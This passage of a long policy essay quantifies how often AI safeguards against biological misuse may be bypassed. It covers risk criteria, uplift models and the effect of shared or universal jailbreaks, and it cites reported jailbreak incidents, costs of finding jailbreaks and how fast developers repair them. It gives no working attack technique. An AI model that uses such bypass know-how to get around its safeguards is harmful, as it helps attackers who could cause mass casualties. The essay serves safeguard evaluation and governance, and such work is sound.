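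No test could confirm either number. At a rate of 1 in 900 million, testers would have to make 900 million complete attempts to see one failure on average. At two weeks each, that is about 35 million years of work for one person. At 1 in 60 trillion, every person on Earth would have to make more than 7,000 attempts. Only about 1 epidemic in 150 would kill 30 million people, so the second number also depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the lognormal curve is a guess.

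A Dutch technical committee's flood-defence proposal, described by TU Delft, helps explain why the line is so steep. The committee suggested a nationwide limit on expected deaths plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies around its average. For one rare type of accident, the standard deviation is roughly N × √F, so capping it also caps F × N², which gives the line a slope of −2. The committee's method gives the constant 0.001 if the country has 1,000 installations.

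Using ten AI models instead of 1,000 plants would raise the constant a hundredfold, but the target would still be about 1 in 600 billion. A regulator could avoid such small targets by letting the line level off below some frequency. If it levelled off at 1 in a billion per year, b would be 1 in 9 million.

Dutch officials did not treat the line as an absolute limit even for chemical plants. According to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on planning and environmental law, it used to be an orientation value that authorities could depart from if they gave reasons. Extending the line to pandemics treats it as more precise than its users ever needed it to be.

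### The targets side by side

The table lists the results from loosest to strictest, with the safety integrity level (SIL) that engineers would assign to a device with the same failure probability.

| Limit for one model | Allowed b | Comparable level |
|---|---|---|
| UK point, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 45 | SIL 1 |
| 100 expected deaths a year | 1 in 120 | SIL 2 |
| UK line, checked only at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 9,000 | SIL 3 |
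| 1 expected death a year | 1 in 12,000 | SIL 4 |
| HSE's 0.075 expected deaths a year | 1 in 160,000 | Beyond the scale |
| UK line, at its binding point | 1 in 580,000 | Beyond the scale |
| Dutch line, at its binding point | 1 in 60 trillion | Beyond the scale |

The UK point and the UK line come from the same political decision about Canvey Island, but their targets differ by a factor of about 13,000. Righetti's 90% ranges for the rate at which people with science degrees or biology PhDs would try to attack each span a factor of 100. Two analysts who agree completely about the attackers could therefore set safeguard targets that differ far more than most estimates of the rate of trying. Only the most extreme estimates of that rate differ by more, and those describe different groups of people.

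Better intelligence about terrorists would therefore not be enough to set the target. Someone first has to decide whether an attack that kills a million people must be rarer than one that kills 50, and by how much. Regulators have not agreed on this for factories either. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy TÜV, calls the variation among their criteria "especially wide". A developer that wants a lenient target can find a respectable precedent for one, which is a good reason to fix the criterion before anyone calculates b.

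### Credit for other defences

An attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to obtain materials, avoid the police and infect enough people. Experts whom Righetti interviewed compared these barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack succeeds only if the holes line up. If the other defences together let through a fraction q of the harm, the model adds b × q × 12,000 deaths, and the allowed b rises to T / (q × 12,000).

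Suppose three new measures come into force. DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request, stops half of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. Better police work catches a quarter of the rest. Faster vaccines and treatments halve the deaths in any epidemic that still occurs. Then q = 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.19. With a cap of 100 deaths, b rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 23. With a cap of 1 death, it rises from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 2,250.

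How much the vaccines raise the allowed b depends on the criterion. Halving the deaths in every epidemic doubles b under a cap on expected deaths or a line with slope −1, and quadruples it under the Dutch line. It doesn't change b under the UK point, because one million and two million deaths are both far above the threshold of 50. Screening and police work prevent attacks altogether, so each raises b by the same factor under every criterion.

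A developer can claim this credit only for improvements on today's defences. Righetti's estimates already assume that practical obstacles, including screening and detection, stop about three-quarters of the science graduates who succeed in the laboratory. The one-in-five chance of an epidemic also allows for public health measures. Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounded the resulting 16% up to one in five. The death tolls come from natural epidemics, in which doctors and governments also tried to limit deaths. Counting today's defences a second time would make the target several times too lenient.

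The multiplication also assumes that the defences fail independently. This may not hold once an attacker gets past an AI model's safeguards, because the model in Righetti's scenario also helps with planning, including how to avoid the other defences. Suppose screening stops 80% of attackers who have no help but only 20% of those the model has helped. The calculation should use 20%, because the attackers who matter here have the model's help. With a cap of 100 deaths, that raises b from 1 in 120 to 1 in 96. Using 80% would give 1 in 24, which is four times too lenient.

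Differences in attackers' skill have a similar effect even if the model gives no advice about screening. Suppose 1 attacker in 10 is resourceful, with a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 50% chance of getting past screening. The others never get past the safeguards and have a 5% chance of getting past screening. Overall, 1 attacker in 200 gets past both. Multiplying the average success rates, 1% for the safeguards and 9.5% for screening, would give only about 1 in 1,050, because it ignores the fact that the attackers who can get past the safeguards are also more likely to get past screening.

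Dependence can occasionally help. For example, if a developer reports suspicious users to the police, a jailbreak attempt makes an arrest more likely. But a regulator should assume that dependence is harmful unless the developer has evidence otherwise. As a precaution, the regulator could refuse to relax b by more than, say, a factor of 3 for all other defences combined, much as the Canadian nuclear proposal of 1978 limited the credit for any one safety system.

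Screening is also outside the developer's control. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how American screening remained largely voluntary for decades, without binding enforcement. The Biden administration then made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, and an executive order under Trump emphasized enforcement and wider coverage. A developer that had relaxed its safeguards because of such rules would have to tighten them again as soon as a government dropped the rules or customers found a supplier abroad.

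AI may also weaken screening directly. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* argues that screening remains essential but is insufficient on its own, partly because AI design tools may produce sequences that are harder to assess by comparing them with known ones. Progress in AI could therefore increase both the uplift and q, and each increase would lower the allowed b.

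### A check against expert forecasts

These targets can be compared with what experts expect protections to achieve, using the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. Of the 46 experts surveyed, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. The survey also included 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the risk of a major human-caused epidemic under 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and re-estimated it for some scenarios with protective measures in place.

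| Situation in 2028 | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts build a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protective measures | 0.4% |

The AI in this scenario adds 0.95 percentage points, nearly the same as Righetti's 0.9. Under the UK point, the allowed b is 2.1% instead of 2.2%. This agreement is only mild support, because Righetti used the survey as evidence and the two estimates cover slightly different risks. The survey includes laboratory accidents and attacks by larger groups, which Righetti leaves out, but excludes epidemics that kill fewer than 100,000 people.

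The protective measures reduce the added risk from 0.95 points to 0.1, leaving about 11% of it. Because the published medians are rounded, the true share could easily be from 5% to 16%. The institute fairly describes this as bringing the risk "close to baseline", but the reduction would miss every target in the table. An added risk of 0.1 points is 1 in 1,000 per year, five times the UK point. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that means more than 100 expected deaths a year. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it means 2,500.

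The 11% reflects three measures combined, so it is not an estimate of b. In the scenario, developers had to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. If the jailbreak protections and the screening worked equally well and independently, and private weights only kept attackers from removing the protections, each would let through about a third of the added risk. If screening did nothing, the protections alone would let through 11%. If screening accounted for nearly all of the reduction, the protections could let through almost all of the added risk. A survey that asked about each measure separately would have been much more useful for setting b.

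The experts also misjudged how soon AI would reach some of these scenarios. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. An AI that scores well on such a test may still not make novices competent in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a trial that measured this directly. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks, either with the internet alone or with AI models from the summer of 2025 as well. With AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

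By the formula, a model with no uplift needs no safeguards. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and its result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Among forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results. If 25% of novices with AI completed the tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median forecast was 0.7%. If 50% with AI completed them, it was 1.3%. Forecasters gave 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded, so the two higher success rates add 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points. The UK point would then allow a b of 1 in 20 for the first and 1 in 50 for the second. xAI's limit is also 1 in 20, but it applies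 to single questions instead of whole attempts.

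## When getting past safeguards takes time or is shared

The targets so far assume, for simplicity, that an attacker gets either all of the model's help or none, and that one attacker's success doesn't help the next. In practice, many safeguards only slow people down. Someone who loses an afternoon to every blocked question and a week to every banned account may still get all the answers eventually. Someone who can't find a jailbreak may also be able to copy someone else's.

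### Counting lost time

Clymer and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing bypass with a count of lost time. Their paper is an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. It includes an "uplift model" that calculates the expected deaths an AI model adds from seven inputs:

- a, the number of attempts per year (N in the earlier formula)
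- D, the average number of deaths per successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers invest before they stop
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t if the AI model does not exist
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an unsafeguarded model
- Q, the number of dangerous requests an attacker makes per week with an unsafeguarded model
- E(r), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting r requests answered

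Experts estimate most of these, with help from tests of the model's abilities, and a red team measures E(r) by trying to get past the safeguards. Expected deaths per year are then

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The integral is the average chance of success. It weights the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who invest that long. The deaths the model adds are R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. That requires p_post(t), the chance of success with the safeguarded model, which comes from

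**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 130 requests and makes 10 a week. Without safeguards, this takes 13 weeks. If getting past the safeguards adds 13 weeks, the attacker has the same chance of success after 26 weeks as an attacker with an unsafeguarded model has after 13.

The printed equation for risk without AI uses p_pre, the success function for the unsafeguarded model, apparently by mistake, since the definitions call for p_none. As printed, it would lead to comparing the safeguarded model with the unsafeguarded one. Because safeguards can only slow attackers down, no model could then add any deaths.

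The equation for p_post also needs a lower limit. If jailbreaking takes so long that using the model is slower than using the internet, the equation puts the chance of success below p_none. Attackers would stop using the model in that case, so the calculations below use p_none as the minimum for p_post.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They also assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards, and that asking more questions per day would not help them. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a developer that bans an account and reports its owner to the police may stop that person altogether, which a count of lost hours captures poorly.

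### How long attackers keep trying

Delay prevents deaths only if attackers give up. Righetti estimates that 32% of the attackers who put in at least a month would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The number who remain roughly halves each time the duration doubles.

If an attack is impossible without AI and takes exactly three months with an unsafeguarded model, safeguards that double the time to six months reduce the share of attackers who finish from 32% to 16%. This halves expected deaths, as would an all-or-nothing safeguard with a bypass probability of 50%.

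Longer delays stop more attackers, but on this curve the number of people who finish an attack falls only in inverse proportion to the time it takes. Cutting that number to 1% of the original would mean stretching a three-month attack to 25 years. Meeting the target of 1 in 120, which caps expected deaths at 100, would take 30 years, and meeting the target of 1 in 12,000, which caps them at one, would take 3,000 years.

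These numbers extend the curve far beyond the evidence for it. Righetti stops at two years, partly because a science graduate who spends longer than that learning laboratory skills could get a PhD instead. Even the slope up to that point is uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for it puts the time needed to reach 1% between about 5 and 2,500 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which Righetti also reports, implies that attackers give up sooner. The table compares the two curves for the same three-month attack.

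| Time the attack takes with safeguards | Attackers who last, Righetti | Equivalent b | Attackers who last, survey | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (no delay) | 32% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| 6 months | 16% | 50% | 15% | 43% |
| 12 months | 8% | 25% | 5% | 14% |
| 24 months | 4% | 13% | 1% | 3% |

The curves almost agree at six months, but at two years the survey's b is less than a quarter of Righetti's. If the survey's curve kept falling as fast as in its last doubling, it would reach 1% after a little over three years instead of 25 years. Reaching the 1-in-12,000 target would still take about 25 years.

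It is unclear how much to trust the survey's curve. Righetti's appendix gives different figures for the same survey, with 50% of attackers lasting three months, 20–25% lasting six and 8% lasting a year. Past plotters seem to have been more patient. Rose Hadshar examined 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and judged that at least 46% lasted three months, 38% six months and 23% a year. Many ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in records of plots, which makes attackers look more persistent than they are.

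The equivalence with b = 50% holds only if attackers would have no chance without AI. Suppose the same attack takes a year with the internet alone, and 8% of attackers would finish it without AI. An unsafeguarded model cuts the time to three months and raises the share who finish to 32%, an increase of 24 percentage points. Safeguards that double the time to six months lower the share to 16%, so the model adds only 8 points, equivalent to b = 33%. If the safeguards add nine months, the model is no faster than the internet and no more attackers finish than would without AI.

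Delay is therefore effective against people whom a model only speeds up, but much less effective against people who could never succeed without one. By Righetti's estimates, about nine in ten of the people who would be capable with a strong unsafeguarded model could never succeed without a model.

An attacker's chance of success also grows gradually over time. The next table applies the full uplift model to Righetti's persistence figures, assuming attackers stop at 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The chances without AI are the survey's median answers for science graduates in the laboratory, with the one-year figure reused for two years. The chances with an unsafeguarded model are invented, and the last column assumes that safeguards double the time needed.

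| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Unsafeguarded model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 16% | 0.8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 8% | 3.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 12 months | 4% | 7% | 30% | 20% |
| 24 months | 4% | 7% | 40% | 30% |
| **Average** | | **0.97%** | **6.0%** | **2.9%** |

The unsafeguarded model adds 5 percentage points and the safeguarded one adds 2, so the delay is equivalent to a b of 39%. Attackers who invest only three months lose all of the model's help, while the most dangerous attackers, who invest two years, keep most of it.

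Measured delays are far too short to double the length of a project. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Seven hours is just over 1% of a three-month project at 40 hours a week, and hardly anyone would abandon the project over it. That figure is for experts. A novice might need weeks or never succeed, but one who can copy an expert's jailbreak doesn't need the expert's skill.

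### One jailbreak for everyone

When attackers share jailbreaks, the assumption that they get through independently fails. In the earlier invented example, 100 people attack each year, the model's help raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and each success kills 10,000. Suppose attackers have an average 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. That could mean each attacker has a separate 1% chance every year, or that a published jailbreak lets everyone through in one year out of 100 and nobody gets through in the other 99.

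| | Separate chances | One shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get through in an average year | 1 | 1 |
| Expected added deaths per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one added attack in a year | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Chance of two or more | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 170 |

Expected deaths are the same with or without sharing, so a cap on expected deaths doesn't distinguish the two cases. Sharing makes years with any added attack less than half as common, but years with several 30 times as common. A criterion line may or may not reflect this difference, depending on whether the analyst counts two attacks in one year as one event or two.

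Expected deaths stay the same only if each attack kills as many people in a year with several attacks as it would alone. Simultaneous epidemics would strain the same hospitals and vaccine factories, so each attack would probably kill more people on average.

Clustering matters less if there are few attackers. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic with an unsafeguarded model at 1.05%. Even in a year when every attacker got past the safeguards, the chance of two or more epidemics would be only about 1 in 18,000. With 100 times as many capable attackers, it would be about 28%.

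The average bypass probability, b, is also unlikely to stay the same once people share jailbreaks, because it then depends on the best jailbreak anyone has published rather than on what attackers can find for themselves. The publisher may be a hobbyist or researcher who means no harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a universal jailbreak "a reusable key". In its July 2026 tests, finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found none and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak, others can use it without paying to find one.

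*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Publishing a jailbreak could not increase the number of AI-assisted attacks nearly as much, because most of those attackers presumably wanted money or access, and far fewer people want to start an epidemic. But it could raise the share of attackers who get past the safeguards from almost none to almost all.

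When the same jailbreak works on several models, each model's target can be looser. In the earlier example of ten models, each had to meet a target of 1 in 2,000 because an attacker could try all ten and the chances were independent. If every jailbreak worked on either all ten or none, trying the other nine would gain the attacker nothing, and 1 in 200 for each would be enough. The hundredfold spread in FAR.AI's costs suggests that real models are far from that extreme, so an attacker who fails on one model can still expect to do better with a weaker one.

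### How long a bypass may stay open

If a public jailbreak is the main way past the safeguards, a developer can restate the target as a limit on how long it works each year. If the safeguards hold perfectly the rest of the time, every attacker knows about the jailbreak, and each needs only brief access at a random moment, then b is the share of the year during which the jailbreak works, so a total of only 3.65 days makes b 1%.

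| Limit for one model | Allowed b | Longest total opening per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK point, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 45 | 8 days |
| 100 expected deaths a year | 1 in 120 | 3 days |
| UK line, checked only at 10,000 deaths | 1 in 9,000 | 58 minutes |
| 1 expected death a year | 1 in 12,000 | 44 minutes |
| UK line, at its binding point | 1 in 580,000 | 54 seconds |

Anthropic expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Under the assumptions above, this would allow a b of 10–20%.

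Not every attacker will have every jailbreak, so a better estimate multiplies the share of the year a jailbreak works by the share of attackers who have it. A published jailbreak that lasts 3.65 days contributes 1%. A secret one that lasts 312 days but reaches only 1 attacker in 100 contributes 0.85%. The attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study lasted 312 days on average. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that officials rate how widely a jailbreak has spread, which it calls diffusion, on a scale from one known only to a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can read online. Anthropic has drafted a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks, which scores how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and allows a higher rating if no quick fix exists.

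The time limit is too lenient when attackers are patient. Someone who works on an attack for three months but needs the model for only an hour can wait for an opening. If one opening occurs each year at a random time, about a quarter of such attackers will be working on an attack when it occurs, so b is about 25% even if the opening lasts only an hour. To meet the target of 1 in 120, the developer would have to limit such openings to one every 30 years. An hour-long opening is almost no use to an attacker who needs continuous help for months.

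Clymer and colleagues rely on this need for continuous help. They simulated attackers who start at random times, then introduced a universal jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards. Attackers already at work kept their progress and from then on advanced as fast as they would with an unsafeguarded model. With the example inputs, risk crossed the tolerable limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer acts in time because it promises to correct the problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access.

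Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary. It starts when the developer notices the problem, which leaves about two months for noticing. Public jailbreaks are easy to notice, but a secret one can last much longer. In the safety case, a red team therefore searches continuously for jailbreaks after release, including on black markets. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that new methods of evasion will emerge after release and more people will try them.

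The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people attack or when. News of a working jailbreak could plausibly attract people who would not otherwise have attacked, and risk would then cross the limit sooner than simulated. However, the published pseudo-code seems to mistakenly count the progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk afterwards.

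The argument fails for attacks that need little time. If a jailbreak lets someone cause mass harm within days, a correction after a month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. If brief access is enough, one public jailbreak a year that lasts 30 days gives a b of 8%, nearly four times the maximum at the UK point.

A slow attack can also need the model only briefly. An attacker might ask every question on the first day, save the answers and work from them for months after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. The uplift model excludes this case through its assumption that extra questions per day are useless. That assumption is reasonable if the most valuable help is troubleshooting, since nobody can ask in advance why next month's experiment failed, but much less so if a good set of instructions is enough. A developer that wants credit for fast repairs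 therefore needs evidence about whether troubleshooting or instructions matter more to attackers.

### How fast developers make repairs

The idea of relying on repair dates back to at least 2024, when *Rapid Response* proposed that developers respond quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to build a defence that resists all of them. The paper noted that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release.

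Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

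The public could use the model for about three days before the suspension. If it had stayed online until the new classifier was ready on 1 July, the technique could have worked for 22 days, or 6% of a year. Cutting off access can therefore keep exposure short even when a repair is slow, but every legitimate user loses the model in the meantime. The repair also had a lasting drawback, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, while CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

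Developers can't fix jailbreaks they don't know about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that most developers have no proper channel for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving such weapons, but their confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks in each model. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether a developer meets a limit on exposure, although the figures would not include the time before a jailbreak was reported.

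## Whether the target survives uncertainty about attackers

If the number of attackers, N, is ten times what the developer assumed, the allowed bypass probability, b, has to be ten times lower. Righetti's best guesses imply 5.2 attackers a year once a strong model exists, but the 90% ranges for the radicalisation rates of biology PhDs and science graduates each span a factor of 100. If the rates for all groups are too high or all too low by up to a factor of ten, N could be anywhere from 0.5 to 52. Under a cap of 100 expected deaths a year, the target is 1 in 120 with 5.2 attackers, but it could be anywhere from 1 in 12 to 1 in 1,200 across that range.

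The other inputs are uncertain too, though independent errors partly cancel. Two inputs that each have a hundredfold range give a product with a range of about 670-fold, not 10,000-fold, because both are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. Righetti's simulations, which vary every input, give a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. A cap of 100 then allows a b of about 8% at the low end and 0.03% at the high end, or 1 in 12 and 1 in 3,050. (The range includes some deaths that would happen without AI, so both figures are slightly too strict.)

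Even this range may be too narrow. If the public record omits most plots, it probably does so for every group of attackers, so the errors in the groups' estimated rates would all be in the same direction. A simulation that draws each group's rate separately would wrongly let those errors cancel.

The eleven people who reviewed the model were about as uncertain as its author. Their typical 90% range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. The ranges widen because each step adds another uncertain factor. For a strong AI model without safeguards, their median range was 0.1% to 3.3% for the chance of an epidemic and 550 to 250,000 for deaths. A limit on how often epidemics happen would therefore leave b uncertain by a factor of about 33, and a limit on expected deaths by a factor of about 450.

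### Why the middle estimate is too lenient

A cap on expected deaths has to account for the chance that there are far more attackers than the developer's best guess. In the invented example, each attacker adds 200 expected deaths if the model has no safeguards, and the cap is 20. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance of one attacker a year and a 10% chance of 100. The median is one attacker, which allows a b of 10%, but expected deaths are then 20 in the likely case and 2,000 in the unlikely one, for an average of 218. To keep the average at 20, the developer has to use the mean of 10.9 attackers, which allows a b of only about 1 in 109.

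Calculating b separately for each case and averaging the results doesn't help, because the two values are 10% and 0.1%, and their weighted average is 9%, nearly as lenient as the median. The developer has to average the deaths first and then divide.

For a log-normal quantity, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on R, the top of the 90% range divided by the bottom. The mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ = ln(R)/3.29.

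| Width of the 90% range | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean | Share of the mean that comes from the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 64% | 17% |
| 100-fold | 2.7 | 76% | 40% |
| 250-fold | 4.1 | 80% | 51% |
| 1,000-fold | 9 | 85% | 68% |

Righetti's figures of 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it are medians, and both have ranges of about 250-fold. If the distributions are log-normal, the means are about 8,000 and 57,000, so the unsafeguarded model adds roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a difference of 12,000 between the medians. This tightens the target from 1 in 120 to 1 in 500 under a cap of 100 added deaths a year, and from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 50,000 under a cap of 1. The means depend on the shape of the distributions. Multiplying the best guesses for each input gives 24,500 added deaths, while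 fitting the curve to the ends of the range instead of the median gives about 70,000. All three estimates are at least twice the difference between the medians.

The mean is the right figure for this kind of cap, but it depends heavily on the cases with the least evidence. With a 250-fold range, about half of the mean comes from the most pessimistic 5% of cases. An analyst who widens a hundredfold range to a thousandfold one, without changing the median, also makes the target more than three times stricter, so a company that wants a lenient target has a reason to claim more certainty than it has. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one step of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

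### Planning for a bad case

A developer can instead choose a b that keeps the toll within the cap even if the true number of deaths is near the top of the range. Using the 95th percentile of 305,000 gives a b of 1 in 3,050 for a cap of 100. The developer could then say it is 95% confident that expected deaths are within the cap. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims of this form, such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain test score will cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year.

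| Figure used for deaths without safeguards | Deaths a year | Allowed b, cap of 100 | Allowed b, cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1,200 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Difference between medians | 12,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Difference between means (log-normal) | 50,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 95th percentile | 305,000 | 1 in 3,050 | 1 in 305,000 |

A percentile is less sensitive than the mean to guesses about the extreme tail, but it ignores whatever lies beyond it. Suppose there is a 96% chance that an unsafeguarded model would add 100 deaths a year and a 4% chance that it would add a million. The 95th percentile is 100, so a cap of 100 would require no safeguards, although expected deaths are about 40,000 a year. Log-normal estimates rarely cause this problem, because their 95th percentile is above the mean unless the 90% range is wider than about 50,000-fold.

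The evidence does not establish that the 95th percentile is the right one. Using the 99th, which is about 960,000 deaths on the same log-normal curve, would make the target another three times stricter. Koessler and colleagues describe the underlying choice as a trade-off between false negatives and false positives. A target that is too lenient leads to more deaths, while one that is too strict blocks legitimate biologists or keeps a useful model off the market. A regulator that considers the first mistake 20 times as bad as the second should choose a stricter rule than one that considers them equal, even if both accept the same estimates.

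### How many attackers would it take?

Once a developer has measured b, it can work backwards by dividing the cap by b. The result is the break-even toll, the number of deaths an unsafeguarded model would have to add for the safeguarded one to reach the cap. The developer then only has to judge whether an unsafeguarded model would add more or fewer deaths than that.

The best guesses come to 24,500 added deaths from 5.2 attackers, or about 4,700 per attacker. The table uses a cap of 100 expected deaths a year.

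| Measured b | Break-even toll without safeguards | Break-even number of attackers a year | Does the model meet the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.2 | Almost certainly not |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | Unclear |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 21 | Probably |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 210 | Almost certainly |

At 10%, the break-even toll is below the bottom of Righetti's 90% range, so the safeguards fail on nearly any view of the attackers. At 0.01%, it is more than three times the top of the range, so they pass on nearly any view. At 0.1%, the answer depends on the rule. The mean of 50,000 gives 50 deaths a year, which is within the cap, while the 95th percentile gives 305, which exceeds it. At 1%, reasonable analysts can disagree, because past incidents and extremist beliefs imply about 0.2 attackers a year, while the best guesses come to 5.2.

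Under a cap of 100 deaths a year, it is unclear whether safeguards meet the target if b, the share of attackers they let through, is between about 0.03% and 8%. Under a cap of 1 death a year, the uncertain range is about 1 in 305,000 to 1 in 1,200. Safeguards that let through 1 attacker in 20 would fail this stricter cap by a wide margin, since they would meet it only if attackers would cause no more than 20 deaths a year without safeguards.

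A break-even number of attackers can mislead if it doesn't specify who they are. On the same best guesses, an unsafeguarded model adds about 67,000 expected deaths for each biology PhD who attacks and 1,200 for each attacker without a science degree. With a b of 1% and a cap of 100 deaths a year, the break-even point is one PhD attacker every seven years or eight attackers without a science degree every year. Righetti expects one PhD attacker about every 22 years, while the median answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies three every two years. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so even for PhDs alone, it's unclear whether the target keeps expected deaths under the cap.

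The calculation does show when better intelligence about attackers would be worth having. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. A developer with a b of 10% already knows it needs better safeguards, and one with a b of 0.01% can release the model under a cap of 100 deaths without knowing whether there are two attackers a year or 20. At a b of 1%, a good estimate of N could change the decision.

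If no such estimate exists, a limit can still have consequences short of a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. That suits the unclear zone well, because it leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it instead of treating the number as decisive.

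### Comparing safeguards without counting attackers

Some decisions don't require an estimate of N. If one classifier gives a b of 1% and another gives 3%, the first results in a third as many added deaths whether there are two attackers a year or 2,000. If the two also cost the same and block equally few legitimate questions, the first is more cost-effective at any N above zero.

A ranking can't show whether the better classifier is good enough, or whether a third option at ten times the price is worth buying. It also becomes unreliable if the safeguards stop different people, because it then depends on the mix of attackers, though still not on their total number. Suppose a developer can afford either an identity check that halves b for everyone except biology PhDs, or closer monitoring of laboratory accounts that halves it only for PhDs. On the best guesses, PhDs account for about 3,000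 of the 24,500 added deaths, so the identity check is much better. But if PhDs attack more than about seven times as often as the best guess, the monitoring is better. The top of Righetti's range is ten times the best guess, and the survey's median is 33 times.

Comparing safeguards against different hazards is difficult for the same reason. A developer deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on biological or cyber safeguards needs to know how the number of biological attackers compares with the number of cyber attackers, though it doesn't need either exact number.

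### The case against treating attackers like accidents

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the risk of bioterrorism with event trees, which break an attack into steps and give each a probability. Nuclear engineers use the same method for reactor accidents. The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support.

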